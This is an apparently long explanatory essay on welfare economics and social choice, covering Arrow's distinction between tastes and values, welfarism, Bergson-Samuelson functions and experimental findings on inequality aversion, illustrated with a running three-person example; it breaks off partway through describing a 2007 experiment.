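# Preferences About Distribution and Fairness in Welfare Theory, and Whose Values an AI System Should Serve

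## What a welfare framework takes in and what it gives out

Welfare economics studies which arrangements are better for a society. Social choice theory is the formal study of how to derive a judgment about a group from the rankings or interests of its members. Both fields rank possible states of society using information about the people who would live in them, so theorists have to decide what that information includes. A person may rank two tax systems by how much money each leaves her, or by how fair she thinks each one is, and the two rankings can differ. Economists and philosophers have argued since at least the mid-twentieth century about which of these rankings should count, and designers of AI systems that learn from people's judgments now face a version of the same choice.

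### From social states to a social ranking

In a welfare framework, people rank social states. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1950, defines a social state as a complete description of how much of each commodity every individual holds, how much labour each one does, how much of each resource goes into each kind of production, and what society does collectively, including "the erection of statues to famous men". Two social states can therefore differ only in which of two strangers gets a loaf of bread, and a third person can prefer one state to the other.

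Each individual then ranks all the states. Arrow requires the ranking to be complete, so that for any two states the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and transitive, so that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The person may order the states by any standard she thinks relevant. For his proof, however, Arrow makes the much narrower assumption that each person compares states only by the commodities she receives and the labour she expends. He says almost all works on welfare economics had made this assumption.

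A utility function assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for the states that the person ranks higher. If Ann prefers one state to another, the numbers 9 and 4 represent her ranking, and so do 2 and 1, or 900 and 0, because the ranking fixes only the order of the numbers. But many writers mean more than this by "utility". Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, use "utility" and "well-being" as synonyms, so that the number measures how well a person's life goes. The word has long had both senses, and this ambiguity causes problems later.

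A profile is a list with one ranking (or utility function) for each person. A social welfare function is a rule that takes in a profile and gives out a single ranking of the social states. It has to do this for every profile that might occur, because the theorist chooses the rule before learning what people prefer.

Majority voting fails to produce a ranking in the kind of problem that welfare economics deals with. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) gives the example of dividing a cake among people who each care only about their own share. Suppose three people divide twelve slices. The division (6, 6, 0) loses to (7, 0, 5) by two votes to one, since the first and third people both gain. That division loses to (0, 5, 7), which the second and third people prefer. But (0, 5, 7) loses to (6, 6, 0), which the first and second people prefer, so the votes form a cycle.

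### Ann, Ben and Cal

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal can live in one of two social states, Equal (4, 4, 4) or Unequal (9, 5, 5), with their numbers listed in that order. Each number measures how well a person's own income, work and living conditions serve that person, on the same scale for all three. It excludes whatever the person thinks about the other two.

Judged by what each receives, all three people prefer Unequal, so the Pareto principle ranks it above Equal. The principle says that if everyone prefers one state to another, society should rank it higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Arrow thought this was beyond debate, except perhaps for someone whose philosophy consists of "systematically denying people whatever they want". Theorists call this version of the principle weak Pareto. Strong Pareto also covers cases where some people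 gain and nobody loses. If Unequal were (9, 4, 4), strong Pareto would still rank it above Equal, but weak Pareto would not rank the two.

Neither version of the Pareto principle can rank many pairs of states. Ann likes a third state, Steep (15, 3, 3), best of the three, while Ben and Cal like it least, so the principle cannot rank it against either of the others. Sen writes that the Pareto comparison "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues", because those issues arise only where people's interests conflict.

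Arrow makes the same complaint with an example from tax policy. Under the usual assumptions, a government can make everybody better off by abolishing an excise tax on one commodity and redistributing income suitably. But many redistributions would do that, some better for Ann and some better for Ben, and the government needs a criterion for choosing among them before it can act. Arrow also sees no reason to consider only changes that hurt nobody, unless one thinks the starting point itself has some ethical authority.

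### Comparing one person with another

Moving from Unequal to Steep gives Ann 6 more and leaves Ben and Cal with 2 less each. Ranking the two states requires an interpersonal comparison, which is a claim that relates one person's well-being to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two kinds. A level comparison concerns who is better off, for example that Ann is better off than Ben in Unequal. A unit comparison concerns the size of gains and losses, for example that Ann's gain from the move is three times Ben's loss.

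For several decades most economists thought such claims had no scientific standing. Sen traces this view to Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". From the 1940s onwards, the new welfare economics therefore relied only on the Pareto comparison. Arrow also accepted the ban on such claims. His impossibility theorem shows that, when there are at least three social states, no social welfare function that uses only people's rankings can at once handle every possible profile of rankings, satisfy weak Pareto, avoid letting one person's preferences always override everyone else's, and rank each pair of states using only people's rankings of that pair.

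The theorem no longer applies once we can compare welfare between people. Sen reports that comparing levels of welfare is enough, even with no measure of how large the differences are. The comparisons need not be exact or available in every case. Few people would hesitate to say that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, and they can say so without a scale that compares every Roman's feelings with every other's.

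### How a rule carries a view about distribution

With comparisons, the theorist can write rules that rank Steep. The sum rule of classical utilitarianism ranks states by total well-being. The maximin rule ranks them by the well-being of the worst-off person in each. Maximin is a version of John Rawls's difference principle, although Rawls compared people's basic resources, which he called primary goods, rather than their welfare.

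| State | Ann | Ben | Cal | Sum | Lowest | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 6.00 |
| Unequal | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 | 5 | 7.47 |
| Steep | 15 | 3 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 7.34 |

Both rules rank Unequal above Equal, but the sum ranks Steep first and maximin ranks it last. Both calculations use the same information about Ann, Ben and Cal, none of whom has expressed an opinion about inequality. The rankings differ only because the rules treat distribution differently.

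The sum counts a unit of well-being the same whoever gets it, but Sen gives a reason to doubt that this makes it neutral. If someone gets less enjoyment out of any given income than other people do because of a handicap, a planner who maximises the sum will give that person a smaller share of a fixed total, since the money produces more enjoyment elsewhere. Maximin ranks (9, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 4) as equally good, because the worst-off person has 4 in each, and so it violates strong Pareto. The usual fix, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so ranks (9, 4, 4) higher.

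The two rules also rely on different comparisons. Suppose a theorist trusts the sizes of the gains and losses in the table but has no idea whether Ben and Cal start from a higher level than Ann. Adding 20 to Ben's and Cal's numbers in every state would then fit what she knows equally well. The sum rule still puts Steep ahead of Unequal by 2, now 61 to 59, but maximin's ranking reverses, because Ann is now the worst off and she does better in Steep. Now suppose the theorist trusts the levels but not the sizes. She could then equally well replace every number with its square root. Maximin's ranking stays the same, but the sum rule switches to Unequal, as the last column shows. The sum rule therefore requires unit comparisons, and maximin requires level comparisons.

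That last column also has a second reading. A prioritarian rule adds up well-being after raising each number to some power r between 0 and 1, which gives extra weight to gains lower down the scale. With r at one half, the rule is the sum of square roots, and it puts Unequal first, Steep second and Equal last. As r rises towards 1 the results approach those of the plain sum, and for these three people Steep overtakes Unequal when r passes about 0.63. (The rule needs a richer scale than either of the other two, with a meaningful zero, because shifting everyone's numbers by the same amount can change its verdict.)

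The theorist fixes r from outside the model. No ranking by Ann, Ben or Cal determines it, and nothing the model takes in can determine or correct it. Such a value is called exogenous, and the choice between the sum and maximin is exogenous in the same sense. Even if Ann, Ben and Cal all thought maximin a terrible rule, the payoffs in the table would be the same.

### Welfarism

The sum rule, maximin and the prioritarian rule all judge social states using only facts about individual well-being. Welfarism is the view that this is the right way to judge them. A welfarist may care a great deal about how well-being is distributed, as a supporter of maximin does, but she denies that liberty, rights or an equal division of goods can make one state better than another except by affecting someone's well-being.

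Blackorby and Bossert defend the view by appealing to Pareto indifference, under which two states are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. They draw on Robert Goodin's argument that a state should count as better for society only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise, a reform may benefit no one and may harm some. They also state a theorem about rules that rank at least three alternatives for every possible profile of utilities. Such a rule is welfarist if and only if it satisfies Pareto indifference and its ranking of any two states depends only on people's utilities in those two.

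The best-known objection to welfarism comes from cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and a reform would move a little of Peter's money to Paul. Paul favors the reform and Peter opposes it. In a second society Paul is rich and Peter is poor, but the reform still moves money from Peter to Paul, and again Paul favors it and Peter opposes it. A welfarist who knows only how each man ranks the options sees the same pattern in both societies, so she can approve the first transfer only if she approves the second. The example is damning for welfarism combined with Arrow's ban on comparing welfare between people, but it is a much weaker objection to welfarism alone. Anyone who can compare welfare levels knows which man is badly off, and maximin then supports the first transfer and rejects the second.

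### When Ben and Cal object to the gap

So far Ann, Ben and Cal have each judged states by what they themselves receive. Suppose now that Ben and Cal know all the facts and still rank Equal above Unequal. Each would rather live with 4 among equals than with 5 in a society where Ann has 9. Ann still prefers Unequal.

If the theorist uses these full rankings, the three people no longer agree, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank the two states, and a majority vote would choose Equal. If she uses only the rankings by personal receipts, Unequal wins unanimously, even though two of the three people, all things considered, prefer Equal. The people, the states and the principle are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from which rankings she uses. Arrow called the rankings by personal receipts a person's tastes and the full rankings her values.

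Ben and Cal may object to Unequal for different reasons. Suppose the gap makes Ben miserable because he passes Ann's house every morning and feels humiliated. Then 5 is too high a figure for his well-being in Unequal, and a careful measurement would have been lower. Suppose Cal's well-being really is 5 and the gap doesn't distress him, but he thinks the arrangement is unjust. His ranking of the two states expresses a judgment about them, which no correction to his 5 would capture.

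A distributive preference is a preference about how goods, burdens or well-being are shared among people. Whether such a preference is part of the well-being of the person who has it is a separate question from whether it should influence what society does. A theorist can accept that Ben's humiliation makes his life worse and still think that society should not arrange incomes to reduce envy. She can also think that Cal's conviction has nothing to do with his own good, but that as a citizen he is entitled to have it counted, much as his vote would be.

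The standard vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. The economist Ng (1990) separates "preference welfarism", in which social welfare depends on utilities that represent people's preferences, from "welfare welfarism", in which it depends on their welfare or happiness. Ben's misery counts under both. Cal's conviction counts only under preference welfarism, and only if his utilities represent his full ranking. Blackorby and Bossert allow that the self-regarding preferences of an autonomous and fully informed person may match her well-being, but they do not assume it. Readers cannot tell from a formula alone whether u stands for a person's full ranking or well-being. The choice of definition settles whether Cal's view of justice counts towards social welfare before anyone has argued that it should or should not.

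## Tastes and values: which ranking enters the social welfare function

Cal's tastes favour Unequal and his values favour Equal. A theorist must choose which of these rankings to put into the social welfare function. Arrow discussed this choice in a short passage of his 1950 article and repeated the passage in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

Arrow starts by letting people rank social states however they like. A member of Thorstein Veblen's leisure class might rank them only by how his income compares with other people's, while a believer in equality might rank them by some measure of how equal incomes are. Arrow needs this latitude because social states include collective activities. If people care only about their own bundles of goods, their rankings don't help decide how much of the national income should go to public spending.

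A person's tastes cover only her own direct consumption. Her values combine those tastes with her general standards of equity, or perhaps her standards of "pecuniary emulation", which means keeping up with richer people. The word "values" therefore doesn't imply approval, and it covers Ben's humiliation as well as Cal's sense of injustice. Ben's humiliation affects his well-being, but it isn't one of his tastes in this narrow sense because it doesn't come from anything he consumes.

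Arrow admits that the boundary between tastes and values is blurred. Someone who appreciates gardens enjoys a neighbour's well-kept lawn much as she enjoys her own, but in a free market her enjoyment of the neighbour's lawn has no direct influence on what happens.

Most people also feel that some preferences are none of a person's business and shouldn't count. Arrow doesn't challenge that feeling, but he argues that deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value judgment and can't be settled a priori. For example, one man dislikes factory smoke ruining his grounds, and another is appalled that there are heathens in Central Africa. These preferences are formally alike, since each man ranks one social state above another. Arrow supposes that most Americans would count the first and ignore the second, but that quite a few would do the opposite. Counting only tastes, meaning preferences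 about one's own consumption, gives the majority's answer only if the theorist lists clean air among the commodities the first man consumes. Otherwise, his dislike of smoke is excluded too.

Arrow therefore concludes that a truly general theory of social welfare must consider people's entire system of values, including "values about values", which are views about which preferences should count. Some writers hold that an ethics without such views is incomplete. Arrow's own framework has no obvious place for them, because it takes in rankings of social states, and "religious dislikes should carry no weight" is not such a ranking. Views of that kind enter only through the conditions he imposes on the social welfare function, which he acknowledges are value judgments.

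Arrow holds that the ranking by values is the one that matters for finding the best social state, because it includes people's "socializing desires", whereas the market responds only to tastes. He compares this difference to Arthur Pigou's distinction between private and social costs. A factory's accounts leave out the damage from its smoke, and the price of bread similarly leaves out what people think about others going hungry.

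### Bergson and Samuelson

Economists already had a different kind of social welfare function, which Abram Bergson introduced in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed in 1947. It assigns a number to every social state and is usually written W(u₁, …, uₙ), where each u represents one person's tastes.

Arrow finds two value judgments in this approach. The first is the strong Pareto principle, applied to tastes. The second is an accepted ordering of possible welfare distributions, which usually favours equality. This ordering is exogenous, meaning that the theorist takes it from some ethical view. Either the sum rule or maximin can serve as the ordering.

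Arrow describes his own function as, in effect, a way of choosing which function of Bergson's type to use. Suppose that Ben is a utilitarian, while Ann and Cal accept maximin. The payoffs to Ann, Ben and Cal are still (4, 4, 4) in Equal, (9, 5, 5) in Unequal and (15, 3, 3) in Steep. Ben ranks Steep first, then Unequal, then Equal, although Steep gives him the least. Ann and Cal rank Unequal first and Steep last, although Steep gives Ann the most. A follower of Bergson has to pick the sum or maximin before she can rank anything. Arrow's function combines the three people's rankings, and if it uses majority vote, Ann and Cal's ranking wins.

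Tastes still matter on this approach, but through their effect on how people's values rank the options. If Ben developed expensive needs that left him worse off in Unequal, Cal might have to revise his own ranking, because maximin depends on how everyone is doing.

### From consumers to citizens

Two of the five conditions in the 1950 article govern how the social ranking responds to individual ones. Under positive association, if x ranks above y socially, and x then rises in some people's rankings and falls in nobody's, x must stay above y. The other condition forbids an imposed function, one that for some pair of states x and y never ranks y above x, whatever people prefer. Under such a function, Arrow writes, "some preferences are taboo". In the extreme case, the function gives the same social ranking whatever the individual rankings are. He associates this with Platonic philosophy and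 its idea of an objective social good independent of what anyone wants.

Together the two conditions resemble consumers' sovereignty, the idea that people's wants as consumers should govern what an economy produces. Arrow renames the idea citizens' sovereignty because his social welfare function takes values as its input.

The two kinds of sovereignty can conflict. Suppose Ann comes to share Cal's opinion, so that all three people now prefer Equal to Unequal, all things considered. Bergson's function still ranks Unequal first, because each of them receives more there. No change in their opinions about justice could reverse this, since the function doesn't take those opinions into account. Relative to the citizens' overall preferences, the function is therefore imposed. Its defender can answer that Ann, Ben and Cal would be worse off in Equal, and that a theory of welfare should record the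 loss even if they accept it gladly.

### Impossibility without values

Someone might hope to escape Arrow's theorem by keeping values out. If people can rank states by any standard at all, from envy to religion, it is hardly surprising that no rule copes with every profile. But Arrow's proof of 1950 uses only tastes, and it adds only that each person prefers having more of a commodity to having less. Two people then share ten units of each of two commodities, in one of three ways:

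| Allocation | Person 1: first good | Person 1: second good | Person 2: first good | Person 2: second good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| y | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| z | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Neither person can get more of one good without getting less of the other, so Arrow's weak assumptions about tastes leave each of them free to rank x, y and z in any order. Consumer theory usually assumes more, namely that people like a mixture at least as well as the worse of two extremes. Because y gives each person the exact average of what x and z give, nobody with such tastes would rank y last. With a third commodity, though, one can build three allocations that even these people could rank in any order.

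The proof also needs the independence condition, under which the social ranking of a pair depends only on how people rank that pair. Arrow gives an example of a voting method, often used in clubs, that violates this condition. Each of three voters gives four points to a first choice, three to a second, and so on. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y, so x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y drops out and the voters score the remaining candidates from 3 down to 1, x and z tie with 7 points each, although no voter has changed how they rank x against z.

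The proof first establishes unanimity. Because the function isn't imposed, society ranks x above y in some profile. If x then moves to the top of both people's rankings, society still ranks x above y by positive association. By independence, it does so in every profile where both people prefer x to y, wherever they place z.

Next, suppose that society ever sides with one person against the other, for example by ranking x above y when person 1 prefers x and person 2 prefers y. Let person 1 rank the allocations x, y, z and person 2 rank them y, z, x. Society ranks x above y by supposition and y above z because both people do, so it must rank x above z, even though person 2 prefers z to x. By independence, society then ranks x above z whenever person 1 prefers x to z and person 2 prefers z to x. Four more arguments of the same kind show that society also follows person 1 on the remaining pairs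 when the two disagree, and positive association covers the cases where person 2 is indifferent or agrees. Person 1 is therefore a dictator, which the fifth condition forbids.

The only way left to avoid a dictator is for society to be indifferent whenever the two people disagree. Suppose person 1 again ranks the allocations x, y, z, and person 2 ranks them z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so society does too. They disagree about y and z, so society is indifferent between those and must therefore rank x above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so society must be indifferent between those as well, which is a contradiction.

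Julian Blau published a counterexample in 1957 that showed Arrow's 1950 conditions needed repair. The conditions required people to be free to rank some three states in any order, but they ruled out only a dictator over all the states. When there are more than three states, Arrow's argument shows only that someone dictates the ranking of those three, and the conditions did not forbid that. In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow required the social welfare function to handle every logically possible profile and replaced positive association and non-imposition with the Pareto principle.

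The repair matters for the argument about tastes because people who care only about their own consumption never prefer a smaller bundle to a larger one, so some logically possible profiles never arise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some versions of the theorem have weaker requirements, but a typical proof still needs people to be free to rank some three alternatives in any order. The original proof holds for a society whose only options are the three in the table. With more options, the theorist must also show that whoever prevails among these three prevails among the rest.

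With a single commodity, the difficulty disappears. Each person can then rank states only by how much of the good she gets. Because these rankings cannot change, conditions on how society should respond to changes in them are satisfied automatically. Arrow gives a rule that satisfies all his conditions. It ranks states by total output, and ranks states with the same total by any fixed ordering of distributions, such as one that puts equal shares first.

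An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking overlooks this exception. Following Sen, it considers two people who can divide a cake 99–1, 50–50 or 1–99, and argues that Arrow's framework excludes the equal division. Ranking 50–50 above 99–1 sides with the second person against the first, which by the argument above makes the second person a dictator. The argument works only if the function must also handle people who would rather have less cake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks about dividing a pie, this requirement makes no obvious sense when everyone is known to want a bigger piece. So the impossibility for tastes comes from the variety of ways people value different goods, and a conflict over shares alone does not produce it.

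Arrow distrusted one-commodity examples. With many goods, total output is undefined until someone chooses a standard for comparing the goods, and that standard usually depends on how income is distributed.

### Bread, wine and the replies to Arrow

Bergson's function also turns a set of rankings into a social ranking, so Arrow applied his theorem to it. He thought most of his conditions were as compelling for tastes as for values, but he was less sure about independence. Suppose bread and wine are the only goods, and everyone agrees on a fair distribution in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers. If all the wine is then destroyed, should the wine-lovers get more than an equal share of the bread?

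Independence implies that the wine-lovers' taste for wine makes no difference, because everyone ranks the remaining options by how much bread she gets, as she would if nobody had ever liked wine. Arrow agreed with that answer but called it a value judgment. Someone who thinks the wine-lovers have lost more, and that this gives them a claim, has a reason to reject independence for tastes and keep Bergson's function.

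Little (1952), replying to Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* in a paper of the same title, rejected such constraints altogether. If tastes change, he wrote, there is "a new world and a new order" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and the new order need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Little also objected that Arrow had described a decision procedure, not a judgment about welfare. A voter can accept a majority vote as binding and still think that the majority chose the worse state.

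Bergson's reply of 1954 was similar. He held that welfare economists base their advice on the ethical values of whoever they are advising, so they can work with one set of values at a time. An official whose only aim was to carry out the citizens' values according to some rule would need what Arrow was looking for, but Bergson considered that a problem for the theory of politics.

Samuelson insisted that a welfare function needs only one profile of individual preferences, whichever turns out to be the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sen in 1977, and later Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin, thought the real disagreement was over whether a function's rankings for different profiles must be related in some way. Without such a requirement, Arrow's theorem does not apply to the function, however many profiles it covers.

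In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, tried to close this gap with impossibility theorems for a single profile. They replaced independence with a neutrality condition: if people's preferences between x and y follow the same pattern as their preferences between z and w, society must rank the two pairs the same way. Samuelson ridiculed the condition with an example about redistributing chocolate. The condition prevents the function from depending on who is rich and who is poor, as in the case of Peter and Paul, so anyone who cares about distribution has good reason to reject it.

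These replies protect Bergson's function from the theorem, but they leave open whose ethical view should go into it. If Ben is a utilitarian and Cal favours maximin, an economist can advise each of them consistently, but the country still has no policy. A theory meant to guide government policy will have to address whose view to use, even if economists call the question political and leave it to another discipline.

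Arrow's own suggestion was that part of each person's values must be a scheme of social and ethical norms, and that these norms must be similar enough from person to person to avoid the impossibility. They need not be identical. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each judge the three states only by how much inequality there is. Each has a favourite level and likes a state less the further it lies from that level in either direction:

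- Ann ranks Steep first, then Unequal, then Equal.
- Ben ranks Equal first, then Unequal, then Steep.
- Cal ranks Unequal first, then Equal, then Steep.

No two of them agree, yet majority voting gives a consistent ranking, with Unequal first, Equal second and Steep last. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always gives a consistent ranking when the number of voters is odd and their preferences have a single peak along a shared scale. The three selfish people who divided twelve slices of cake had no such scale, and their votes formed a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2013 evidence from Christian List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to the single-peaked pattern. Counting people's values may therefore make a social ranking easier to reach, provided they agree on the scale along which they differ. A fourth citizen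 who judged incomes by desert might rank Unequal last, which would break the pattern.

### Interests and judgments

Sen (1977) distinguished combining people's conflicting interests from combining their judgments about what would be best for society, two tasks that Arrow's framework treats alike. In *Consistency between tastes and values*, Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000) equate Sen's interests and judgments with tastes and values. The match is close but not perfect, since avoiding daily humiliation is in Ben's interest even though it isn't one of his tastes.

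Combining people's interests takes different information from combining their judgments about justice. To weigh Ann's interests against Ben's, a planner needs to compare their welfare. Majority voting is a poor substitute, because two people can vote to take a third person's share. When Ann and Cal disagree about whether a pay gap is just, the planner needs to know their reasons. Cal's lower income doesn't make him more likely to be right about justice, although he may know things about living on it that Ann doesn't. Arrow's exclusion of welfare comparisons between people is therefore a bigger obstacle to combining interests. Allowing these comparisons lets a planner combine interests without running into Arrow's impossibility theorem. It helps less with combining judgments, because the planner can't tell from Cal being worse off than Ann how much weight to give his opinion about justice.

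Rankings alone don't show which task a theorist faces. The Institute for New Economic Thinking essay makes a related point with the judgment of Solomon. The real mother most wants to keep her child, but she would rather the other woman have him than see him die. The other woman most wants the child herself, but she would rather see him dead than with his mother. Solomon infers that the other woman is unfit to raise him and gives him to his mother. The independence condition forbids this reasoning, because his choice between the two women depends on how one of them ranks a third option, the child's death.

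The essay then gives the same pattern of rankings to a nature lover and a sports enthusiast arguing over whether to leave a reserve alone, build a swimming pool in it or build a tennis court. Here a judge could reasonably decide either way. Solomon can use the women's rankings as evidence about their characters only because he knows what the options are.

### A consistency test for one person

Tastes and values can also conflict within a single person. Gravel and colleagues propose a test for such conflicts. Like Bergson, they put only tastes into the social welfare function, but they use each person's own values to restrict the tastes she can consistently put forward.

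Their example is Bob, a member of parliament who campaigns for laws against illegal immigration. Bob employs Anita, an illegal immigrant, as a babysitter because she costs less and doesn't complain when he and his wife come home late. His taste, meaning what serves him, favours a liberal immigration law.

Gravel and colleagues divide Bob's values into two kinds. End-values limit which social rankings he finds acceptable, and his require restricted immigration to rank above unrestricted immigration. Aggregation-values limit how society may derive a social ranking from individual tastes. For example, as a democrat he might hold that whatever serves everyone's interests should become law.

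The test supposes that everybody has Bob's taste. In symbols, a taste C passes if F(C, C, …, C) is an acceptable ranking for every aggregation function F that the person regards as legitimate. Bob's taste fails, because a country full of people who wanted to employ Anita would unanimously support the law that he opposes. The test adapts the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative. A stricter test would require the social ranking to be acceptable whatever tastes other people have, but this would make Bob answerable for tastes he can't control.

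The first application concerns the claim that extra income benefits people less as they get richer, which economists usually treat as a fact about people. Suppose someone accepts the sum rule and approves of every progressive transfer, meaning a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one that doesn't reverse their positions. Gravel and colleagues prove that she passes the test if and only if her utility function is strictly concave, which means that each extra unit of income adds less utility than the one before.

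For example, suppose two people have incomes of 6 and 2, and a transfer of 2 units from the richer to the poorer leaves each with 4. If everyone's utility is the square of income, total utility falls from 40 to 32, so the transfer is worse under the sum rule, even though she approves of it. If utility is the square root of income, the total rises from 3.86 to 4, so the transfer is better under the sum rule too. To keep both the sum rule and her approval of such transfers, she has to assume that marginal utility diminishes.

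If maximin replaces the sum rule, any utility function that rises with income is compatible with approving of progressive transfers, at least in the sense that maximin never ranks such a transfer as making things worse. A second result takes health into account. A person who accepts the sum rule and approves of transfers from richer, healthier people to poorer, less healthy ones must have a utility function in which extra income does at least as much good when health is bad as when it is good. Sen's example of someone whose handicap reduces the enjoyment she gets from money violates this requirement. A utilitarian whose own enjoyment would shrink in that way has to give up either the sum rule or her belief in such transfers.

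The test doesn't determine which she should give up. Gravel and colleagues imagine a committed utilitarian who dislikes inequality but gets more pleasure from each extra penny than from the last. She is willing to change her utility function and asks which concave one to adopt. They admit they have no answer. She also probably couldn't adopt one by choice, because how much pleasure money brings her is not an opinion. Bob's conflict is easier to resolve, because he can dismiss Anita or change his politics.

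People who each pass the test individually can still fail it as a group. Suppose Ann's utility is ten times the square root of her income and Ben's is the square root of his. Both functions are strictly concave, and both people accept the sum rule and approve of progressive transfers. If Ann has 9 units of income and Ben has 1, moving 4 units to Ben makes their incomes equal but lowers total utility from 31 to about 24.6. The transfer is therefore worse under the sum rule, even though both of them think it is right.

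## How people rank distributions: models and experiments

So far, we have assumed that Ben and Cal object to the gap. Economists have studied real preferences of this kind since at least the early 1980s, mostly by having people divide money. Their results give some idea of what a theorist leaves out by counting only tastes.

### A formula for disliking inequality

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who care about their own payoff but also dislike having less than others and dislike having more. For person i in a group of n people, it is

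Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n−1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n−1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is her own payoff, and both sums run over everyone else. The first sum adds up how far she is behind each person who has more, and the second how far she is ahead of each person who has less. Dividing by n−1 turns the totals into averages. Her utility is therefore her own payoff, minus α times her average shortfall, minus β times her average lead.

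Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for Ann, Ben and Cal. In Unequal, Ann is 4 ahead of each of the others, so her utility is 9 − 0.25 × 4 = 8. Ben is 4 behind Ann and level with Cal, so his average shortfall is 2 and his utility is 5 − 1 × 2 = 3. Cal's utility is also 3.

| State | Payoffs (Ann, Ben, Cal) | Utilities (Ann, Ben, Cal) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Unequal | 9, 5, 5 | 8, 3, 3 |
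| Steep | 15, 3, 3 | 12, −3, −3 |

Ben and Cal now prefer Equal, so the unanimity for Unequal has disappeared and Equal wins a majority vote.

Ben prefers Equal only if his α is above 0.5, and Ann would need a β above 1.25 to prefer it. Fehr and Schmidt keep β below 1, since anyone with a higher β would throw away her own money to reduce her lead. So their function cannot represent an Ann who agrees with Cal that Equal is better, all things considered. It also gives Ben and Cal the same value, 3, although the gap makes Ben miserable and Cal merely disapproves of it. This causes trouble when a social rule that is itself averse to inequality is applied to these numbers.

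An α of 1 is high. *Social Preferences*, a review by Fehr and Charness (2023), cites a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi of 297 estimates from 41 articles, in which the average α is 0.43 and the average β is 0.34. With those averages, Ben's utility in Unequal is 4.13, so he narrowly prefers it to Equal and the preference for Unequal is still unanimous. In games where players respond to one another's moves, the average α is 0.73, perhaps because players see each other as opponents. With that α, Ben prefers Equal again.

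These estimates describe how people feel about money in experiments, whereas Ben's 5 measures his well-being. *Most people would sacrifice some life satisfaction in exchange for a more equal society*, by Cooper, Fredrich and Poortinga of Cardiff University, comes closer to his situation. They asked people about gambles with life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, some affecting only the respondent and some affecting a whole population. They report that 87% would give up some of their own life satisfaction for more equality. According to their model, the average person would accept a drop of about one point in Britain's average if everybody then had the same level. Ben and Cal accept a drop of about that size when they choose 4 over 5. But the choices were hypothetical, and because they were between gambles, it is hard to separate people's dislike of inequality from their dislike of risk.

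### Choosing with a stake

In a dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Somebody who cared only about money would give nothing. Fehr and Charness put the average gift at around 20% of the sum.

In an ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither person gets anything. Many people refuse very uneven offers, and the average offer is about 40% of the total. Someone with an α of 1 would refuse any offer below a third, because their dislike of being so far behind would outweigh the money.

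But the same people can look entirely selfish in a market. Suppose that two strangers compete for an offer of 3%, and that each would refuse anything below 40% if she were alone. If each expects the other to accept, both accept, because refusing would not prevent the unequal outcome. Urs Fischbacher and colleagues found that such beliefs do drive behaviour when responders compete. Arrow said that the market responds only to tastes. These experiments show that someone who saw only people's market behaviour could easily conclude that they had no views about distribution.

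To find out what kind of preference someone has, researchers need to see many choices at different prices. Rudolf Kerschbamer's test pairs an equal division with a series of unequal ones, some of which put the chooser ahead and some behind. An altruistic person values the other's payoff in both positions. An inequality-averse person will pay to raise it when she is ahead and to lower it when she is behind, and a spiteful person wants it lower in general. Fehr and Charness compile the results:

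| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian students | 33.7% | 11.9% | 3.2% | 48.9% |
| Denmark, broad sample | 47.1% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| United States, broad sample | 27.5% | 41.9% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| Germany, broad sample, 2016 | 13.4% | 64.8% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| Germany, broad sample, 2018 | 11.5% | 67.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |

In the broad sample from each of the three countries, more than three quarters of people cared in some way about the other person's payoff. Students are selfish much more often, which matters because many early experiments used them.

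But people who care about others don't always prefer equality. An altruistic Ben would be glad that Ann has 9 and would choose Unequal. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin offered students a choice between 400 for each person, and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other. Half chose the second option, giving up 25 so that the other person, who would otherwise have had the same amount as them, got 350 more. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel found that students of economics and business cared about the total and about the worst-off person but hardly at all about inequality as such. When Fehr and two colleagues repeated the comparison with other people, including students of other subjects and junior bank employees, most preferred equality to a larger total.

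### Greed or desert

A dictator who keeps most of the money may be greedy, or she may think she deserves it. In 2007 Alexander Cappelen and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. Participants chose how much to invest, and chance decided whether each person's investment doubled or quadrupled. The experimenters then pooled the output of two people and asked each how to divide it.

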